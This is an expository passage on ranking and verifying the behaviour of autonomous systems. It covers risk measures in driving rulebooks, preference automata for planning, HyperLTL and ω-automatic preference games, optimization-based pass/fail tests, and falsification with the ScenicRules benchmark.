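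### Four plans for passing pedestrians

Wongpiromsarn works through an example in which a car drives at 15 meters per second toward a group of pedestrians on the sidewalk, 25 meters ahead. There are four scenarios:

- With probability 0.98, nobody enters the road.
- With probability 0.001, someone steps or falls into the road whatever the car does.
- With probability 0.009, someone crosses if the car slows down at all, taking this as a sign that it is yielding.
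- With probability 0.01, someone crosses only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s².

The top rule scores a collision by the square of the impact speed. Below it comes lane keeping, scored in meters of deviation. At the bottom are the flow of traffic and passenger comfort, with no order between them. The car has four plans:

| Plan | Chance that someone enters the road | Collision score if someone does | Lane | Traffic flow | Comfort |
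|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brake gently, at 1 m/s² | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Brake hard, to a stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Keep speed and shift 1 m sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Gentle braking makes a collision less severe but ten times as likely. Expected harm rises from 0.001 × 225 = 0.225 to 0.01 × 175 = 1.75. Other measures give a different picture:

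| Collision risk | Keep speed | Brake gently | Brake hard | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0.225 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 |
| VaR at 99.9% | 0 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 99% (worst 1% of cases) | 22.5 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR at 99.9% (worst 0.1%) | 225 | 175 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 | 0 | 0 |

Any of the four plans can rank first, depending on the measures and thresholds. With expected value and a threshold of zero, the two plans that risk a collision rank below the other two. Hard braking ranks above shifting because it stays in the lane, but shifting ranks first if the designer accepts a deviation of a meter. With VaR at 99.9% and a threshold of zero, keeping speed ranks first because its collision risk counts as zero and it violates nothing else. This choice amounts to capping the probability of a collision at 0.1%.

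Gentle braking wins if the designer uses the worst case with a threshold of, for example, 200. Keeping speed then exceeds the threshold, shifting loses on the lane rule, and hard braking is worse for both traffic and comfort. Gentle braking can also win under CVaR, but only if CVaR averages over less than about the worst 0.13% of cases and the threshold is at least 175. With a lower threshold, gentle braking has some excess risk and loses to the plans that avoid every collision. A threshold of 175 is hard to defend because it means accepting a collision with a pedestrian at 48 km/h.

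The probabilities matter as much as the measure. If the chance that slowing down draws someone into the road were below about 0.03%, instead of 0.9%, gentle braking would have lower expected harm than keeping speed. The choice of rules matters too. Wongpiromsarn based the example on an incident in Romania, where a Tesla steered around someone who had fallen in its path and crashed into an oncoming car. The example has no rule about hitting other vehicles, so it may make shifting sideways look safer than it would be on a busy road.

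A regulator who sets the rules, their scores and their priorities has therefore not yet determined what the car should do. The specification should also include the risk measures and thresholds. An auditor needs these to check a plan, along with a model of how people react.

### When the risk ranking contradicts the rulebook

Being a preorder doesn't guarantee that the new ranking respects the old one. Suppose two policies both drive past the pedestrians without slowing down. If someone steps out, one swerves around them in time and the other drives straight on. In 99.9% of cases the two drives are identical, and in the other 0.1% the original rulebook prefers the swerve, so the swerving policy is clearly better.

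Suppose we measure collisions by VaR at 99.9% and lane keeping by expected value, both with a threshold of zero. Both policies then have a collision risk of zero, because VaR at this level is unaffected by anything that happens in only 0.1% of cases. The swerving policy has a small lane risk and the other has none, so the policy that hits the pedestrian ranks higher.

A positive threshold on the collision rule can have the same effect with any of the measures. Using expected values with thresholds of zero avoids the reversal, but then negligible differences in safety override everything else. One compromise is to use expected value with a very low threshold for the top rule, and to test the specification on pairs of policies like this one.

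### Computing a policy with a known gap

Choosing among four plans is easy, but a real controller has infinitely many policies to consider. Existing rulebook algorithms work for the risk-aware version only if the designer uses expected values and violation scores that add up along the trajectory. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, from September 2026, removes both restrictions. It describes a policy by a list of numerical parameters and treats the risk on each rule as a black box the algorithm can query for any policy.

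The main assumption is that risk can't change too fast. For each rule, the algorithm needs a constant *L* such that moving the parameters by a distance *d* changes the risk by at most *Ld*. Suppose there is one parameter, *L* is 10, and the policy at the center of an interval of width 0.2 has a risk of 5. Every policy in the interval is within 0.1 of the center, so its risk lies between 4 and 6. If the algorithm has already found a policy with a risk of 3, it can discard the whole interval.

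When there are several parameters, the algorithm does the same with boxes. For the top rule, it repeatedly discards boxes that can't contain the best policy and splits the widest remaining box in half. If it finds a policy that meets the rule's threshold, it stops looking for lower risks and searches for all the policies that meet the threshold. It then moves to the next rule and searches only among the policies that remain.

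When the computing budget runs out, the algorithm returns a policy and, for each rule, a bound on how far the policy's excess risk is above the lowest achievable among the policies remaining at that stage. The paper proves that these bounds are valid for any finite budget and, under further assumptions, shrink to zero as the budget grows. It tests the method on a synthetic problem with a known optimum and on a simulated highway merge with CVaR-based rules for collisions, braking by the car behind, headway and comfort.

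The sampling planners give no such bound on how much better another policy could have done. But the guarantee depends on the constant *L*. If the true risk changes faster than the designer assumed, for instance because a slightly later merge suddenly leaves no gap, the algorithm may discard the box that contains the best policy. The number of boxes needed can also grow exponentially with the number of parameters. While the bound on the top rule is above zero, the returned policy may be slightly worse on that rule than the best policy.

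### From temporal goals to a preference automaton

Risk measures supplement the ranking with the designer's attitude to risk. In *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu use only the ranking and compare policies only as far as it allows. The designer writes goals as temporal-logic formulas about finite trajectories and states which goals are better than others, leaving some pairs unranked if necessary. In the bee example, the goals are the four classes of flight described earlier, and the middle two are incomparable.

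A program turns these goals into a *preference automaton*, the same kind of model that Rahmani and Fu learn from comparisons:

1. It builds a small automaton for each formula, which tracks whether the trajectory so far satisfies that formula.
2. It runs all these automata side by side. Each combined state then determines which formulas a trajectory ending there satisfies.
3. In each combined state, it keeps only the most preferred of the satisfied formulas. If the designer prefers visiting A to visiting B, a trajectory that visits both counts the same as one that visits only A.
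4. It groups states with the same most preferred formulas. One group is at least as good as another if each of its formulas is at least as good as some formula in the other group.

The resulting relation on trajectories is a preorder. The automaton reads one trajectory and places it in a group, unlike the automata in some verification methods, which read two at once.

### Comparing policies by upward-closed sets

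A set of outcomes is *upward-closed* if, for every outcome in it, the set also contains everything at least as good. Each such set is one way to separate outcomes that are good enough from those that are not. Under the *strong stochastic order*, one policy ranks above another if, for every upward-closed set, it is at least as likely to produce an outcome in that set, and for at least one such set it is strictly more likely to do so.

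This comparison needs no utility function, because the result holds for every utility function that agrees with the ranking. In the delivery example, utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 amount to 0.9 points for not breaking down and 0.1 more for arriving on time. Any utility function that agrees with the ranking likewise assigns points, on top of some constant, for ending in upward-closed sets. A policy that is at least as likely as another to end in every such set therefore gets at least as many points on average.

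The strong order rightly leaves the original puzzle open, because neither policy beats the other. The shortcut arrives on time half the time but breaks down half the time, while the late policy never does either. In the case of the two cars, the strong order ranks the policy that swerves higher, because that policy is as likely as the other to have an uneventful drive and less likely to hit someone. The strong order could therefore be used to check risk-aware rulebooks for any choice of measures and thresholds that ranks a dominated policy higher.

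*Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* includes a numerical example with four outcomes ordered like the bee's flights. In terms of the bee, three policies have these probabilities:

| Outcome | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulips, then another kind (best) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Two kinds, not tulips first | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Only tulips | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Worst class | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

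Apart from the empty set and the set of all outcomes, there are four upward-closed sets:

| Upward-closed set | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Best or two kinds | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best or only tulips | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Anything but the worst | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Policy 1 has the highest probability in every row, so it beats the other two. Policies 2 and 3 are incomparable, because policy 3 reaches the best outcome more often and policy 2 avoids the worst more often. Choosing between them depends on how close the middle outcomes are in value to the best and the worst, which the ranking doesn't specify. If the best outcome has a utility of 1, the worst 0, and both middle outcomes *m*, then policy 2 has an expected utility of 0.8*m* and policy 3 has 0.3 + 0.2*m*, so policy 2 is better exactly when *m* is above one half.

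Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu also use two less conservative orders, which check fewer sets. The *weak* order checks only sets made up of one outcome and everything at least as good as it. This drops the row "anything but the worst", so policy 3 beats policy 2. The *weak\** order checks, for each outcome, the set of all outcomes except that one and any worse than it. This drops the row "best only", so policy 2 beats policy 3.

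The two orders thus give opposite results from the same ranking, and each goes beyond what the ranking supports. A designer who picks the weak order has in effect decided that reaching the best outcome matters and that avoiding the worst has no separate importance. A practical reason to accept this is that the number of upward-closed sets can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Ten mutually incomparable outcomes have 1,024 such sets, whereas the weak order needs at most one set per outcome, plus the trivial ones. When the ranking compares every pair of outcomes, all three orders are the same.

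### The garden experiments

To find a policy that no other beats, the planner combines the preference automaton with a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the possible states, the available actions and the probability of each result. For each set used in the chosen order, one objective is to maximize the probability of ending in that set. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu prove that every Pareto-optimal policy is unbeaten under the corresponding order.

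The researchers tested this in a simulated garden. The bee's battery lasts 12 steps. It has to hide whenever a roaming bird enters its cell, and it can't pollinate in the rain. The combined model had 36,649 states and took about five seconds to build. For each of the three orders, they drew 1,000 random sets of weights on the objectives and computed the policy with the highest weighted sum for each set. As the theorem predicts, none of the 1,000 policies beat another under the order used.

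However, these policies behave very differently. With reliable movement, one policy computed for the weak order visits two kinds of flowers, not starting with tulips, on 81% of flights and visits only tulips on 12%. For another, the figures are 1% and 74%. No policy achieves the best outcome on more than about 24% of flights, because it takes at least 12 steps and a single delay is enough to prevent it.

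The researchers also compared reliable movement with movement that takes the bee to the intended cell only 70% of the time, using equal weights on the objectives:

| Movement and order | Best | Two kinds | Only tulips | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, all three orders | 24.1% | 5.3% | 69.9% | 0.7% |
| Unreliable, weak | 0.8% | 82.1% | 12.0% | 5.1% |
| Unreliable, strong | 0.2% | 93.1% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
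| Unreliable, weak* | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% |

When movement is reliable, the bee flies seven steps to the tulips and then tries to reach another kind of flower. When movement is unreliable, both parts of this plan are much less likely to succeed, and the bee usually settles for two kinds in the less preferred order.

Weighting the sets equally amounts to choosing a utility function. The designer never stated how good the middle outcomes are relative to the best and the worst, so the weights determine it. The best outcome belongs to every set and gets the full weight. Each middle outcome belongs to one of the three sets under the weak order, two of the four under the strong order, and two of the three under the weak\* order, so its utility is one third, one half or two thirds of the best outcome's. This fits the results for unreliable movement, where the bee reaches the best outcome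 less often as the value of the middle outcomes rises.

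## Proving that a system satisfies a ranking

The bee's planner searched for policies that no other policy beats. A verifier instead starts with an existing controller and tries to prove that no available trajectory beats the one the controller produces. This is hard even when the surroundings are predictable enough that a controller always produces the same trajectory from the same start.

### Why one trajectory is not enough

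Most formal verification deals with *trace properties*. A trace is the record of one run, here called a trajectory. A trace property is a set *P* of acceptable trajectories, and a system satisfies it if every trajectory the system can produce belongs to *P*. "Never hit anything" and "eventually reach the goal" are both trace properties.

No fixed set *P* of acceptable trajectories can express the shortest-route requirement from Sogokon and colleagues. Suppose their robot takes six steps. If no shorter route exists on this floor, *P* has to contain that trajectory. If someone then removes an obstacle and opens a four-step route, *P* has to exclude the same trajectory.

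Being unbeaten is therefore a *hyperproperty*, a condition on a whole set of trajectories. Formally, a trace property is a set of trajectories, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets. The idea comes from computer security, where secrecy is also a hyperproperty because checking whether a program leaks a password requires comparing runs with different passwords.

### Writing the requirement in HyperLTL

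Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL, a temporal logic with variables for whole trajectories. A formula begins with quantifiers: ∀π means "for every trajectory π" and ∃π means "for some trajectory π". The rest of the formula describes the chosen trajectories in step with one another, and a subscript marks which trajectory each statement is about. Besides □ ("always"), the shortest-route requirement needs the operator U ("until"):

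> ∀π ∀π′. □own_π → ¬(¬goal_π U (goal_π′ ∧ ¬goal_π))

The quantifiers range over all trajectories available to the robot from its starting cell. The label "own" holds as long as a trajectory follows the robot's actual policy. The part in the outer brackets describes π′ reaching the goal while π is still on its way. The formula therefore requires that no available trajectory reaches the goal sooner than the robot's own. For a different ranking, the designer replaces the bracketed part with a formula for "π′ ≻ π".

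Both quantifiers in this formula are ∀, so checking it takes relatively little memory. Clarkson and colleagues show that for formulas with only one kind of quantifier, the memory needed grows with the logarithm of the number of states in the system. Once a formula switches between ∀ and ∃, checking it is PSPACE-hard in the size of the system. It is then at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and all known algorithms for the hardest of these take exponential time in the worst case. Each further switch adds another exponential to the general bound. With only ∀, the checker can look for a single combination of trajectories that violates the formula, whereas with ∀∃ it has to establish that every π has a suitable partner.

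Some natural questions about rankings involve a switch between quantifiers. The claim that some trajectory is unbeaten has the form ∃π ∀π′. A developer who replaces a controller might want that, for every trajectory of the old controller, the new one has a trajectory at least as good. This requirement has the form ∀π ∃π′.

In 2014, Clarkson and colleagues built a prototype that verified formulas with one switch on systems of up to ten states in about ten seconds, but it did not scale to a thousand states. Tools have improved, but Macedo and Pacheco still called such formulas "particularly challenging" in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (December 2025). They describe one existing tool that requires the user to supply the trajectory for each ∃, and another that examines only finite beginnings of trajectories. Their own tool automatically finds counterexamples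 for models written in Alloy, a design language for software, but it searches only up to a number of objects that the user sets, so a larger model could still contain a counterexample if it finds none.

### An automaton that reads two runs

*Games with ω-Automatic Preference Relations* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2025) studies a whole class of rankings of infinite runs at once, so that each ranking doesn't need a new formula. A delivery that ends can count as an infinite run in which the robot stays at its destination forever.

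They represent a ranking as a finite automaton that accepts a pair of runs *x* and *y* if *y* is preferred to *x*. Unlike the automaton for the robot bee, it reads two runs together, one position of each at a time. Because the runs never end, acceptance can't depend on a final state. Instead, each state is labeled with a whole number, and the automaton accepts if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. A relation that such an automaton can represent is called *ω-automatic*, where ω stands for an infinite sequence.

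Three states are enough for the ranking "reach the goal in fewer steps". The automaton stays in "undecided" until at least one run arrives. It then moves permanently to "*y* first" if *y* arrives before *x*, and to "*x* first or tie" otherwise. Only "*y* first" has an even number.

Many rankings fit this format. The designer can take any finite list of temporal-logic requirements and rank runs by which requirements they meet, with strict priorities if desired. This covers a rulebook of pass/fail rules, even if some of its priorities are undecided. A rulebook whose scores fall into finitely many bins also fits, provided that an automaton can recognize each bin.

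Mean-payoff rankings, which compare the average reward per step over an endless run, can't in general be expressed by a finite automaton. Bruyère and colleagues cite a proof by Suguman Bansal and colleagues. Intuitively, the automaton would have to track how far one run's total is ahead of the other's, and that gap can grow too large for any fixed number of states to record. A designer who wants the lowest average delay over years of operation therefore can't rely on the results below.

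### Checking coherence

Even with infinitely many runs, a program can check whether a ranking is transitive by analyzing the automaton that defines it. The program looks for three runs such that *z* ≽ *y* and *y* ≽ *x* but not *z* ≽ *x*. It runs three copies of the automaton side by side, one for each comparison, and searches for runs that make the first two copies accept and the third reject. If the automaton has 10 states, the three copies have at most 1,000 joint states. If there is a violation, there is one in which all three runs eventually repeat, so a finite search is enough. To check reflexivity, the program verifies that the automaton accepts every run paired with itself.

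Bruyère and colleagues prove that both checks are NL-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems in the class NL. A problem is in NL if an algorithm that is allowed to guess can solve it using memory that grows only logarithmically with the size of the input. Every problem in NL has a polynomial-time algorithm, so checking coherence is computationally efficient.

### Searching for a better run

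Bruyère and colleagues study games in which several players move along a graph, each with their own ranking of runs. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can obtain a run they prefer by changing only their own strategy. With a single player, this is a strategy whose run is maximal, meaning that the player prefers no other available run to it, so finding an equilibrium is the same problem as finding a maximal trajectory.

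The other players can represent the system's environment. If their strategies are fixed and they have no preference between runs, the equilibrium check tests only whether the system could have done better against them with a different strategy.

To test a player's strategy, the algorithm combines three automata into one, called their *product*:

1. the automaton for that player's ranking;
2. an automaton that accepts only the run that the current strategies produce;
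3. an automaton that accepts every run the player could obtain while everyone else keeps to their strategy.

The product accepts exactly the pairs consisting of the current run and a better available run. If it accepts no pairs, the strategy is unbeaten.

Suppose a delivery robot starts in room S and has to reach room G. It can go straight through a door or take a corridor C, so the possible moves are S to G, S to C and C to G, and once in G it stays there. Its controller takes the corridor. With the ranking "fewer steps", the product has five reachable states:

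| Step | Robot | Alternative | Ranking automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | S | undecided |
| 1 | C | C | undecided |
| 1 | C | G | alternative first |
| 2 onward | G | G | tie, if the alternative took the corridor |
| 2 onward | G | G | alternative first, if it took the door |

The last state repeats forever and carries an even number, so the product accepts. The search has found a better run, straight from S to G. If the door is locked, that move disappears and only three states remain, none of which carries an even number, so the product accepts nothing. Because the search has covered every possibility, this proves that the controller's run is the best available in the graph.

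For games with any number of players, checking an equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, so it requires only polynomial memory but may take exponential time. The difficulty comes from the players' joint memory, since ten players whose strategies have four memory states each can be in more than a million joint states. The hardness proof assigns one player to each cell of a computer's memory, so that together they can carry out a long computation. Another player decides whether to let the computation run, and prefers to do so only if it accepts. A robot alone in a building is far from this worst case, but a car among ten road users with complicated strategies is closer to it.

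### When every run is beaten

Before testing any controller, a designer may want to know whether an unbeaten run exists. Bruyère and colleagues prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete even for one player. The question has the form ∃∀, and their method tests its negation, that every run is beaten by another. They remove *y* from the ranking automaton, which leaves an automaton that accepts every run *x* for which some better run exists. An unbeaten run exists if and only if this automaton rejects some run. Checking whether it accepts every run takes the most computation, and remains PSPACE-hard even for rankings already known to be coherent.

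The answer can be no, as one of their examples shows. The graph has two positions. The player can stay in the first for any number of steps or move to the second and remain there forever, like a machine that either keeps working or shuts down for good. Suppose the designer prefers every run with a shutdown to the run without one, and prefers later shutdowns to earlier ones. Working forever is the worst run. A shutdown after 10 steps is worse than one after 11, which is worse than one after 12, and so on without end.

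This ranking is transitive and has no cycles, so it passes the coherence check, but no controller can satisfy it. A designer who checked only coherence would start looking for one in vain.

Endless improvement is impossible if the ranking sorts all runs into finitely many grades, with ties inside each grade. Bruyère and colleagues prove that an equilibrium then exists for any number of players, and that strategies with finite memory are enough. The designer of the machine could get finitely many grades by treating all shutdowns after the hundredth step as equally good. Checking whether a ranking has finitely many grades is again NL-complete. A rulebook with *n* pass/fail rules has at most 2ⁿ grades, so there is always a run that no other run beats. The condition isn't necessary, since "fewer steps to the goal" has infinitely many grades but a finite graph always has a best run under it.

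One could require a run that is *at least as good as* every available run, not just one that no available run beats. Bruyère and colleagues reject this version because it can be impossible to meet even in very simple games. If a player can choose between only two runs and the ranking leaves them incomparable, neither is at least as good as the other.

### The pass/fail test for cars

A car's position and speed vary continuously, so there is no finite graph to search. The pass/fail test in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* instead uses optimization to look for a better trajectory. It compares two trajectories by the most important class of rules that each one violates. The trajectory whose class is less important is better. If both violate the same class, the one with the lower violation score is better, and equal scores count as a tie. This comparison is coarser than a rulebook,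 because a trajectory can tie with another that does better on every lower-ranked rule.

Given a candidate trajectory, the test first looks for another trajectory that violates nothing. If it finds none, it allows violations of the least important class, then of the next class up, and so on through all combinations of classes. It never allows violations of a class more important than any the candidate violates, because a trajectory with such a violation couldn't beat the candidate.

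The researchers drew three candidate trajectories by hand, and all three failed. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| Others present | Violations by the candidate | Violations by the trajectory found |
|---|---|---|
| Moving vehicle, parked vehicle, pedestrian | minimum speed 0.682 | minimum speed 0.539 |
| Moving vehicle, two parked vehicles, two pedestrians | pedestrian clearance 0.01, lane keeping 0.23, clearance from moving vehicles 0.22 | lane keeping 0.124, minimum speed 0.111 |
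| Moving vehicle, parked vehicle, two pedestrians | lane keeping 0.025, clearance from moving vehicles 0.01 | lane keeping 0.028, minimum speed 0.742 |

The third candidate failed because of a clearance violation of 0.01. The trajectory that beat it was much slower and strayed slightly more from its lane, but the rule on clearance from other vehicles ranks above the rules on speed and lane-keeping.

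The trajectory used to reject a candidate doesn't have to be optimal. In the second scenario, the researchers had already computed a trajectory that stays in its lane and violates only the minimum-speed rule, with a score of 0.646. Minimum speed is the lowest-ranked rule, so this trajectory ranks above both trajectories in the table.

In the third scenario, the controller first stopped the car behind the parked vehicle, which violates only the minimum speed. The researchers thought this might be undesirable, so they also allowed the car to leave its lane and obtained a trajectory that drives around the vehicle. But their ranking places lane keeping above minimum speed, so by their own definition stopping is better than driving around, and the trajectory they preferred would fail if submitted as a candidate. As with Collin and colleagues' car in the narrow lane, the ranking doesn't match what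 its authors want.

### Rejections have a witness

When a car fails this test, the better trajectory proves the failure. A pass means only that the search found no better trajectory, and this search can miss some for at least two reasons. It chooses the controls one short time step at a time, so it can steer the car into a situation where no legal next step exists, even though a different earlier decision would have avoided the problem. It also covers each vehicle's rectangular safety zone with circles, which take up more room than the rectangle, so it may reject a gap that is wide enough.

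Logs of recorded drives can also refute some requirements that they can't prove. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018) study programs that watch a system's runs as they occur and try to decide whether it meets a requirement. They prove that if a requirement uses only ∀, no finite set of observed runs can establish it unless it is trivially true, because the next run might violate it. But two runs can be enough to prove a violation. If two cars face the same situation and one does strictly better, the log proves that the other car's trajectory was not the best available, though no number of logs can prove that a trajectory was the best. Logs usually can't prove or refute requirements that mix ∀ and ∃, because a later run might provide the match that an earlier run lacked, or lack a match itself. Simulation-based searches for failures can't establish a requirement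 by sampling either.

A monitor does not have to keep every recorded run. Finkbeiner and colleagues discard a run when another one places stricter requirements on future runs. With a total order, the monitor would only need to store the best run seen so far from each situation and compare each new run with it.

In the robot's locked-door example, by contrast, the search covers the whole graph, so passing the check proves that the robot satisfies the ranking. For continuous systems, the box-splitting algorithm in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* gives a partial guarantee by bounding how far its policy can fall short of the best one.

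### What counts as available

The robot that takes the corridor fails when the door is open and passes when it is locked, so the verdict depends on how accurately the robot's alternatives are modeled. A car with newly improved brakes may fail a test it passed last year because its old controller doesn't use the better options those brakes provide. A manufacturer that understates how hard its car can brake removes alternatives from the comparison, which makes the car more likely to pass.

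The right way to simplify the model depends on the verdict. To prove that a trajectory is unbeaten, the model of the alternatives must include everything the system can really do. It may also include impossible trajectories, since a candidate that beats or matches those too is still unbeaten. To prove that a trajectory is beaten, the better trajectory must be one the system can really produce, but the model may leave others out. A model that includes impossible trajectories and also omits possible ones supports neither verdict. In ordinary verification of a trace property, adding behavior to the model before proving that the system complies is always safe.

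The options available to a system also depend on what it can observe. Suppose a car slows down before a blind corner and nobody turns out to be there. Keeping its speed would have been just as safe and made more progress, so that trajectory ranks higher and the cautious car fails the test. The car could physically have driven faster, but it couldn't observe that this was safe. A fair test would compare policies that use only what the car could observe, which brings back the problem of ranking probability distributions.

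An auditor therefore has to specify the ranking, the car's physical limits, and what the car can observe. All three are worth publishing together, because two auditors who use the same rulebook but different models of the car can reach opposite verdicts on the same drive.

### Comparing with a fixed reference

A weaker requirement avoids most of these difficulties. The designer picks one run as a reference and requires every run of the system to be at least as good, rather than requiring that no available run be better. This is a trace property, because each run passes or fails on its own. The set of passing runs stays the same when other runs become available.

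Bruyère and colleagues note that such a set is easy to construct for any ranking in their framework, as long as the reference eventually repeats. Fixing the reference as one of the ranking automaton's two runs leaves an ordinary automaton that reads one run. Its number of states is at most that of the ranking automaton times the length of the reference. Standard model checkers can then prove that the system complies, and a recording of a single completed delivery is enough to judge that delivery.

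If the reference for the delivery robot is the route through the corridor, the robot has to arrive within two steps. Its controller meets this requirement whether or not the door is open. That is convenient for the verifier, but the requirement no longer requires the robot to use a better option when there is one, so the robot may never use an open door.

The robot may also be unable to meet the reference. If furniture blocks the corridor while the door is locked, every run fails, and the requirement doesn't distinguish a robot that waits from one that rams the furniture. A fixed reference therefore lacks the guidance that a ranking provides when every option is bad.

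One reference also covers only one starting situation, and a designer who writes a separate reference for each situation is making a list again. A simple baseline controller could generate the references automatically, much as Hajieghrary and colleagues used a replay of the human driver as the comparison for their controller. The requirement then relates two runs again, the system's and the baseline's, in the same surroundings. If both controllers are fixed, it needs only ∀ quantifiers, and nobody has to search through all the alternatives. But a car can do better than a poor baseline in every situation and still drive badly.

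Designers can also use references to test the ranking itself. Bruyère and colleagues point out that one can verify that every run preferred to a given reference has some desired property. For example, a designer could take a slow, uneventful drive as the reference and check that every run ranked above it is free of collisions. If the check finds a collision, the priorities or scores are wrong, and the designer learns this before building a controller.

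A designer can also combine the two kinds of requirement by looking for an unbeaten run that strictly beats a given reference. For one player, deciding whether such a run exists is PSPACE-complete, as it is without the reference. The machine that should shut down as late as possible still has no such run, because every run is beaten. Beating the reference alone is easy there. If the reference shuts down after 100 steps, a controller that shuts down after 101 beats it.

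## Testing rankings in simulation and against human judgment

Proving that no better trajectory exists requires a model small enough to search completely. The software of a self-driving car is far too large for that, so engineers run it in a simulator and look for drives that violate the ranking. This tests whether the car follows the ranking, but a car can follow a bad ranking perfectly, so researchers test the ranking separately by comparing it with people's judgments.

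### Searching for failures

*Falsification* is an automated search for situations in which a system violates its specification. ScenicRules' *Falsification of Driving Systems*, part of the documentation for a driving benchmark, describes it as a loop:

1. A program picks values for the details that a scenario leaves open, such as another car's speed.
2. A simulator runs the driving system in that situation.
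3. The program scores the resulting trajectory on each rule of a rulebook.
4. It uses the scores to pick the next values, and the loop repeats.

The scenarios are written in Scenic, a programming language for describing situations with some details left open. VerifAI, a toolkit that works with Scenic, runs the search.

Step 4 is harder when there are several objectives, because the search has to compare failures to find which is worse. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses a rulebook for this comparison. Its program divides the range of each open detail into buckets and favors those that have produced the worst failures so far, with a bonus for buckets it has rarely tried. It also keeps a list of the worst failures. A new failure replaces any on the list that the rulebook ranks as less bad, and if two failures are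 incomparable, the program keeps both, so the search works with a partial order.

In one test, a car crossed an intersection with five other vehicles and had to stay at least 5 meters from each, which made five objectives. With priorities among them, the search violated four objectives, or all five when it ran several simulations in parallel. Without priorities, it violated three, or four in parallel. The researchers also merged the objectives into one that counted as violated only if all five were, and the search found nothing. This would be expected if the search got no credit for violating four of the five, but the merged version also used an older search method, which may also have contributed.

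### The ScenicRules benchmark

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on this method. Its 19 rules range from avoiding collisions with pedestrians to limiting jerky acceleration. Because 19 rules can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways, the researchers sorted them into seven groups, and a designer mainly sets priorities between groups.

The benchmark includes 200 common scenarios. Half involve two other vehicles, and the other half add a pedestrian. The researchers selected them from 4,848 combinations of maneuvers and positions, so that every combination they left out differs from a selected one in at most two respects. Another 27 near-accident scenarios come from Californian reports of collisions involving autonomous vehicles. A language model turned the reports into Scenic programs, which typically needed only minor corrections by hand.

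The researchers tested two driving agents on 30 versions of each scenario. One follows a given path using fixed control rules, and the other learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of drives that violated at least one rule, which the researchers call counterexamples:

| Scenarios | Path follower | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 76.6% | 96.9% |
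| Common, with pedestrians or cyclists | 86.4% | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 96.5% |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 98.0% | 92.7% |

The search deliberately returns to conditions that cause trouble, so these rates do not estimate how often failures would occur on the road. Some of the violations may be minor, since the rules cover comfort and staying near the center of the lane.

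A counterexample can even be the best drive available. In one scenario, the car goes straight through an intersection while an oncoming vehicle turns left. In one run the two collide. In another, the car swerves to avoid the collision but leaves the drivable area and ends up on the wrong side of the road. The benchmark counts both runs as counterexamples, although the rulebook may have required the swerve. It therefore tests whether a drive broke any rule, which is a trace property, and not whether a better drive was possible. Testing that would take a further search, like the one in Xiao and colleagues' pass/fail test.

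Finding no violation in 30 samples would be only weak evidence of compliance, because they cover very little of a scenario in which several quantities vary continuously.

### The error value

ScenicRules also measures how serious the violations are. It gives each rule a weight of 2ᵐ, where *m* is the number of rules with lower priority. A trajectory's *error value* is the sum of the weights of the rules it violates.

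Chang, Xu and colleagues introduced this error value in *Dynamic, Multi-Objective Specification and Falsification of Autonomous CPS* (2024) to steer the search. Suppose five rules are ranked from top to bottom, and the search first finds a drive that violates the bottom four, then one that violates only the top rule. The 2021 method discards everything it learned from the first drive when it finds the second. The two drives have error values of 15 and 16, so a search that uses these values keeps learning from both.

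If every rule is pass/fail, the error value never contradicts the rulebook, for the same reason that large enough weights can reproduce strict priority. The error value can contradict a rulebook with graded scores because it ignores how severe each violation is. For example, a hard collision inside the lane ranks above a gentle one that also crosses the lane boundary, as it does under Veer and colleagues' pass/fail rules.

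The error value also ranks trajectories that the rulebook leaves incomparable. Consider a rulebook with three rules, in which lane keeping ranks above using turn signals and there are no other priorities:

| Rule | Lower-priority rules | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 1 | 2 |
| Clearance | 0 | 1 |
| Turn signals | 0 | 1 |

One trajectory violates only lane keeping, and another violates only clearance by passing too close to an obstacle. The rulebook doesn't rank these trajectories, because neither rule outranks the other. But their error values are 2 and 1, so the one that violates clearance looks better. If the designer adds two comfort rules below clearance, the weight of clearance rises to 4 and the order reverses, even though the designer has never compared lane keeping with clearance.

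The benchmark's software also has a function that compares two trajectories directly. It can return "noncomparable", according to *Rulebooks*, another page of the ScenicRules documentation. This function is the better choice for judging a pair of drives, while the error value is useful for guiding a search.

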